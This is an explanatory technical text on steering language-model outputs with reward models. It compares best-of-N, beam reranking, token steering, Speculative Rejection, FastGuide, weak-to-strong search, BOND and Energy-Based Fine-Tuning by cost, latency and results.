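Two systems can use the same total computation but have very different response times. The drafts in a best-of-N pool do not depend on one another, so a computer can generate them in parallel. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that the waiting time therefore hardly depends on N until the pool fills the processor's memory. In their tests, one H100 with 80 gigabytes could hold 120 drafts at a time. A pool of 480 needed either four processors or four consecutive batches on one processor, and the consecutive batches took four times as long.

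When a processor generates only a few texts at once, it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so a handful of extra drafts may add almost no delay. On a busy server, the extra drafts use capacity that could have gone to other users' requests.

Beam rounds and draft revisions have to wait for one another, which is why Energy-Based Decoding took 128 seconds where direct generation took 12.

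Token steering adds a delay at every token. *Length Value Model* (2026) measures this delay for a scorer that predicts output length. The scorer evaluates all the candidate tokens in one call, in which each candidate can attend to the shared text but not to the other candidates. The call took 32 to 34 milliseconds whether there were two, three or five candidates. One such call per token would add about 4.2 seconds to a 128-token reply and about 17 seconds to a 500-token reply.

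The scorer also has to stay in memory during token steering. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter scorer takes up 14 gigabytes, plus space for its stored results for the text so far. With best-of-N, the scorer can run on another machine and receive only finished drafts.

| Method | Extra computation per output | What has to wait | Memory | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
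| Fine-tuned model | None | Nothing | One model | Weights, or the owner's training service |
| Best-of-N | N − 1 more drafts and N scores | Scoring waits for the drafts | N drafts at once, or one at a time | Text only |
| Beam-search reranking | About as much text as a pool of B·N drafts, with more scoring | Each round waits for the last | B prefixes and B·N blocks | Continuations of a given opening |
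| Token steering | A scorer call at every token | Each token waits for the scorer | Both models throughout | Token probabilities |
| Draft revision | Repeated rewriting and scoring | Each revision waits for the last | One draft per chain, plus the scorer | Continuations, or gradients for some methods |

### Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on drafts that it throws away. Speculative Rejection (Sun et al.) stops generating many of these drafts early. It starts with far more drafts than the processor could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, it scores the unfinished texts, drops a fixed share with the lowest scores and continues with the rest. It repeats this whenever memory runs short, then returns the finished text with the highest reward.

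In one example with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues scored each response after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same winner. A real system can't identify the winner in advance, so it has to stop a fixed share of the responses and risk losing the best one.

With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Speculative Rejection on one processor reached the same reward as best-of-N on 16 to 32 processors, in a similar time. GPT-4-Turbo also compared the outputs with those of best-of-120. The table shows the length-corrected win rates in per cent.

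| Base model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.0 | 58.8 |

The 20-point lead on Llama-3-8B is odd. Best-of-N had stopped improving on that model at about 480 samples, so a larger starting pool is unlikely to explain it. Rejection based on early scores may have removed a kind of bad text that the final score misses, but the experiment does not test this. The reward saving was smaller for the instruction-trained model, whose shorter replies allowed fewer rounds of rejection.

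The same idea works inside a beam search. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reasoning step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens and finishes only the best ones. If a step is 200 tokens long and the search keeps 4 of 16 candidates after 64 tokens, it generates 16·64 + 4·136 = 1,568 tokens instead of 3,200. The search can also process the short beginnings in large batches, because they take up little memory, and switch to smaller batches for the candidates it keeps.

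On maths problems this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with about the same accuracy. The score after 32 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.78 with the score of the finished step, rising above 0.9 after 64 tokens. Cheshmi and colleagues compare this with a simple model in which every token adds an independent amount to the score. In that model, the correlation after τ of L tokens is √(τ/L), so it reaches 0.8 only after 64% of the text. For an attribute that depends on the ending, early scores could predict the final score far less well than in either the experiments or the model.

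A scorer trained for early rejection can make better decisions, but it takes more compute to set up. The method in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) generates about the first 1,024 tokens of each reasoning path, then appends a few learned marker tokens and runs them through the base model with a small trained add-on. The check is fast because it reuses results already in memory. However, labeling the training data required sampling up to 32 continuations of each prefix. In the break-even formula, the labeling raises S and early rejection lowers e, so the method saves compute overall only if the system will produce many outputs.

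### FastGuide

A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text, and a reward model's gradient can guide it. At each step, the program provisionally fills the masked positions, scores the result with the reward model, and uses the gradient to adjust the token scores at those positions. If it permanently fills only one position per step, each token requires a full pass through the diffusion model plus a forward and a backward pass through the reward model.

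Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that the adjustment from the reward model changes little from one token to the next, at least at positions where the diffusion model is confident. The diffusion model's own predictions do have to be updated, because two words that are each likely on their own may not fit together. FastGuide, which appeared in September 2026, therefore works as follows:

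1. Pick the eight masked positions with the most confident predictions and compute the reward model's adjustment once for all of them.
2. Fill the first position.
3. Before filling each of the others, update the diffusion model's prediction by recomputing only a few positions near the last token and the next one.
4. If the updated prediction gives no token a probability of at least 0.5, leave that position for a later round.

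One round takes one full pass, one reward calculation and seven small updates, whereas the sequential method would need eight full passes and eight reward calculations.

The table averages results over three benchmarks for two diffusion models. Every method generated four texts per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The last column is a separate judge model's score from 1 to 5.

| Model | Method | Seconds | Reward | Judge |
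|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | Best-of-4, no guidance | 7.5 | 2.84 | 4.07 |
| | Sequential guidance | 26.9 | 3.78 | 4.14 |
| | FastGuide | 7.7 | 3.34 | 4.08 |
| LLaDA-8B | Best-of-4, no guidance | 8.2 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| | Sequential guidance | 32.4 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| | FastGuide | 8.0 | 3.29 | 3.98 |

On individual benchmarks, sequential guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as unguided best-of-4. FastGuide took only 0.9 to 1.3 times as long, but it kept only about half of sequential guidance's gain in reward on Dream-7B and less than a third on LLaDA-8B. FastGuide and unguided best-of-4 performed almost equally under the separate judge, so these results don't show that guidance is worth using at this budget.

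### One scorer for several base models

Fine-tuning changes one set of weights, so a developer who runs four base models has to fine-tune four times. A scorer that takes plain text can serve all four. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, build such a scorer from two small language models, one before preference training and one after. The reward of a text is the difference between their log-probabilities:

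```
r(y) = log p_tuned(y) − log p_untuned(y)
```

This difference can also score unfinished text. If the tuned model matched the tilted distribution exactly, the ratio of its probability for a prefix s to the untuned model's would be V(s)/Z, where V(s) is the average weight of the prefix's completions. The developer gets a prefix scorer without training a separate one. However, the average is over the small untuned model's completions, and the large frozen model may continue the same prefix differently.

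The small pair then ranks blocks of text in a beam search. The program converts the text to the small models' tokens before scoring, so the large model can have a different vocabulary. One pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steered two larger GPT-2 models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On summaries, the search did better than best-of-16 and came close to direct fine-tuning of the large models. On sentiment, adding the difference between the small models' token scores at every step worked better than the search when the vocabularies matched and Zhou and colleagues had tuned the strength of the added difference.

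On general instructions, guidance from ready-made pairs of 7-billion-parameter models raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models themselves won only about 10% of the time. It also raised the win rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was available only as a paid service, from 16.0% to 20.1%.

Search through a paid service has an extra cost, because the service may process the whole text again for each new block. With a 500-token prompt and a 400-token reply, one line of search in blocks of 100 requires the service to process 500 + 600 + 700 + 800 = 2,600 tokens. Blocks of 20 raise the total to 13,800. Zhou and colleagues used blocks of 100 for this reason. Services that store earlier results would reduce the cost.

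Later token-steering methods also reuse small scorers on larger models, though some need a shared vocabulary. BBox-Adapter, a 2024 method that Dai and Du describe, needs only text. It trains a scorer on the base model's outputs with the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation, then applies the scorer in a beam search.

A scorer trained for one base model may work poorly with another. A developer who switches base models therefore avoids another training run only if the old scorer passes a test on the new model's samples.

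### Control that depends on the scorer

An energy function has no effect when someone runs the base model without it. If a company publishes its model's weights and uses an energy function to reduce toxicity on its own website, people who download the weights get the uncontrolled model. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so people who download the fine-tuned weights also get its effect, although further training can weaken or remove it.

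A company's own system may also skip the scorer because of a timeout, a software update or a switch to a backup server. The text will still look fluent, so nobody may notice. An unscored reply may be acceptable when the scorer controls an attribute such as politeness. If the scorer enforces a safety requirement, the system should return a fixed message when the scorer is unavailable, and it should log the score and scorer version for every output.

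Because the scorer is separate from the language model, a developer can correct a faulty scorer and the correction applies to the next request, whereas a model fine-tuned with that scorer has to be trained again.

### Training on the outputs of best-of-N

A developer whose usage has passed the break-even point can train the base model to imitate the reranked system. The simplest way is to run best-of-N on a set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected outputs with supervised learning. With the invented figures above, best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts takes 160 GPU-hours. A reranked system in use already produces such examples, so the developer may only have to save them.

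The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests training a second model, as a control, on outputs picked at random from the same pools. If the model trained on the scorer's choices is no better than the control, the scorer or the pool provided no useful signal, and any improvement came from the extra training alone.

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to match the best-of-N distribution more directly. Since this distribution reweights the base model's outputs by rank, their reward for an output is the logarithm of the share of base-model outputs that score no higher. They combine supervised training on best-of-N outputs with reinforcement learning on this reward, which reduces the KL divergence between the model and the best-of-N distribution in both directions.

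On news summaries with N = 8, an equal mix of supervised training and reinforcement learning came close to the best-of-N distribution, as measured by KL divergence in both directions. The mix raised the average rank about as much as reinforcement learning alone, and more than supervised training alone.

A large N would make training slow, so Sessa and colleagues reach it in stages. Taking the best of two outputs from a best-of-2 system is equivalent to taking the best of four from the original model, and ten stages of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. Their practical version generates only three texts per prompt, one from the model being trained and two from an "anchor" model, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the trained model's earlier weights. The trained model's text gets a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor texts and 0 otherwise. A text of median quality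 among the anchor's outputs scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ · ln 16 = ln 0.5, exactly the logarithm of its rank, 0.5.

On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method achieved more reward at a given KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The reward levels off with a fixed N but keeps rising with repeated stages, so a second judge has to determine when to stop. *Faster WIND* (2024) speeds up the repeated procedure by solving directly for the point it approaches. Dai and Du describe that point as a tilt by the model's win rate against itself.

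A developer can also fine-tune the model and keep the reranking. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) trains the base model so that the best of N samples is good, even if a typical sample is not. This training can favour more varied samples, but the model must still generate N drafts for every output.

### Energy-Based Fine-Tuning

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi and colleagues introduced in March 2026, does not start from an existing scorer. It needs example completions, like supervised fine-tuning, but it compares whole stretches of generated text with them instead of single tokens. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a long vector of features φ, taken from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. The loss is the squared distance between two averages, averaged over prompts:

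```
loss = ‖ average φ of the model's completions
         − average φ of the real completions ‖²
```

For each prompt, the model generates n completions y₁ to y_n, and each gets the reward

```
r_j = 2 φ(y_j)·φ(y_real) − (2/(n−1)) · sum over i ≠ j of φ(y_j)·φ(y_i)
```

The first term is large when a completion resembles the real one. The second lowers the reward when a completion resembles the model's other attempts, which discourages the model from producing the same safe answer every time. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward completions more likely. The main experiments also rescale the features so that a few strong ones do not dominate, and some runs add the ordinary next-token loss.

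The name EBFT comes from a version of the method with a KL penalty. The solution to that version is the starting model's distribution multiplied by exp(−χ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is a vector of features and the weights χ depend on the prompt. The energy is therefore a weighted sum of features, like the one Ji and colleagues fit to measurable statistics. EBFT never computes χ. The experiments also left out the KL penalty, so the formula illustrates the idea but does not describe the trained models exactly.

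The baselines were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a checkable reward (passing unit tests for code, BLEU for translation). The coding model was Qwen2.5-1.5B and the translation model was Llama-3.2-1B. A lower held-out loss means the model predicts real solutions better. The next two columns average three coding benchmarks, and the fourth column covers the one benchmark whose programming languages were absent from the training data.

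| Method | Held-out loss | Correct, one answer | Correct within 16 | New languages | Translation (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 50.6% | 0.644 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% | 46.5% | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% | 53.1% | 0.697 |
| EBFT | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% | 52.4% | 0.725 |

EBFT clearly beats supervised fine-tuning on code, without worsening held-out loss as reinforcement learning does. It is only slightly more accurate than reinforcement learning. The table gives each method's best results, and Jelassi and colleagues tried more settings for EBFT. On translation, reinforcement learning rose to 0.724 when it started from a model with some supervised training, while EBFT rose to 0.734.

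EBFT is also slow. One pass through the coding data took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning, though Jelassi and colleagues call the EBFT implementation under-optimised. They generated only 8 tokens at a time for code and 4 for translation, tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and did not test attribute control. A developer with a few thousand polite replies could try EBFT in place of supervised fine-tuning, but one who has only a politeness scorer would need BOND or ordinary reinforcement learning.

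### What moving control into the weights loses

Once a model has been trained to imitate the energy-guided system, a developer can no longer change β for each request or remove the energy for users who do not want it. There is also no longer a scorer checking the model's replies. Suppose 10% of the base model's replies are rude. With a perfect scorer and independent drafts, best-of-16 would return a rude reply about once in 10^16 requests. A model trained to imitate best-of-16 might still be rude once in a hundred requests, because training only approximates its target.

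Keeping the scorer and using it to choose from a small pool of drafts recovers much of this protection. If the trained model is rude 1% of the time, two independent drafts will both be rude once in 10,000 requests. This takes one extra draft per output instead of 15. The real improvement will probably be smaller, because rude replies often cluster on the same difficult prompts.
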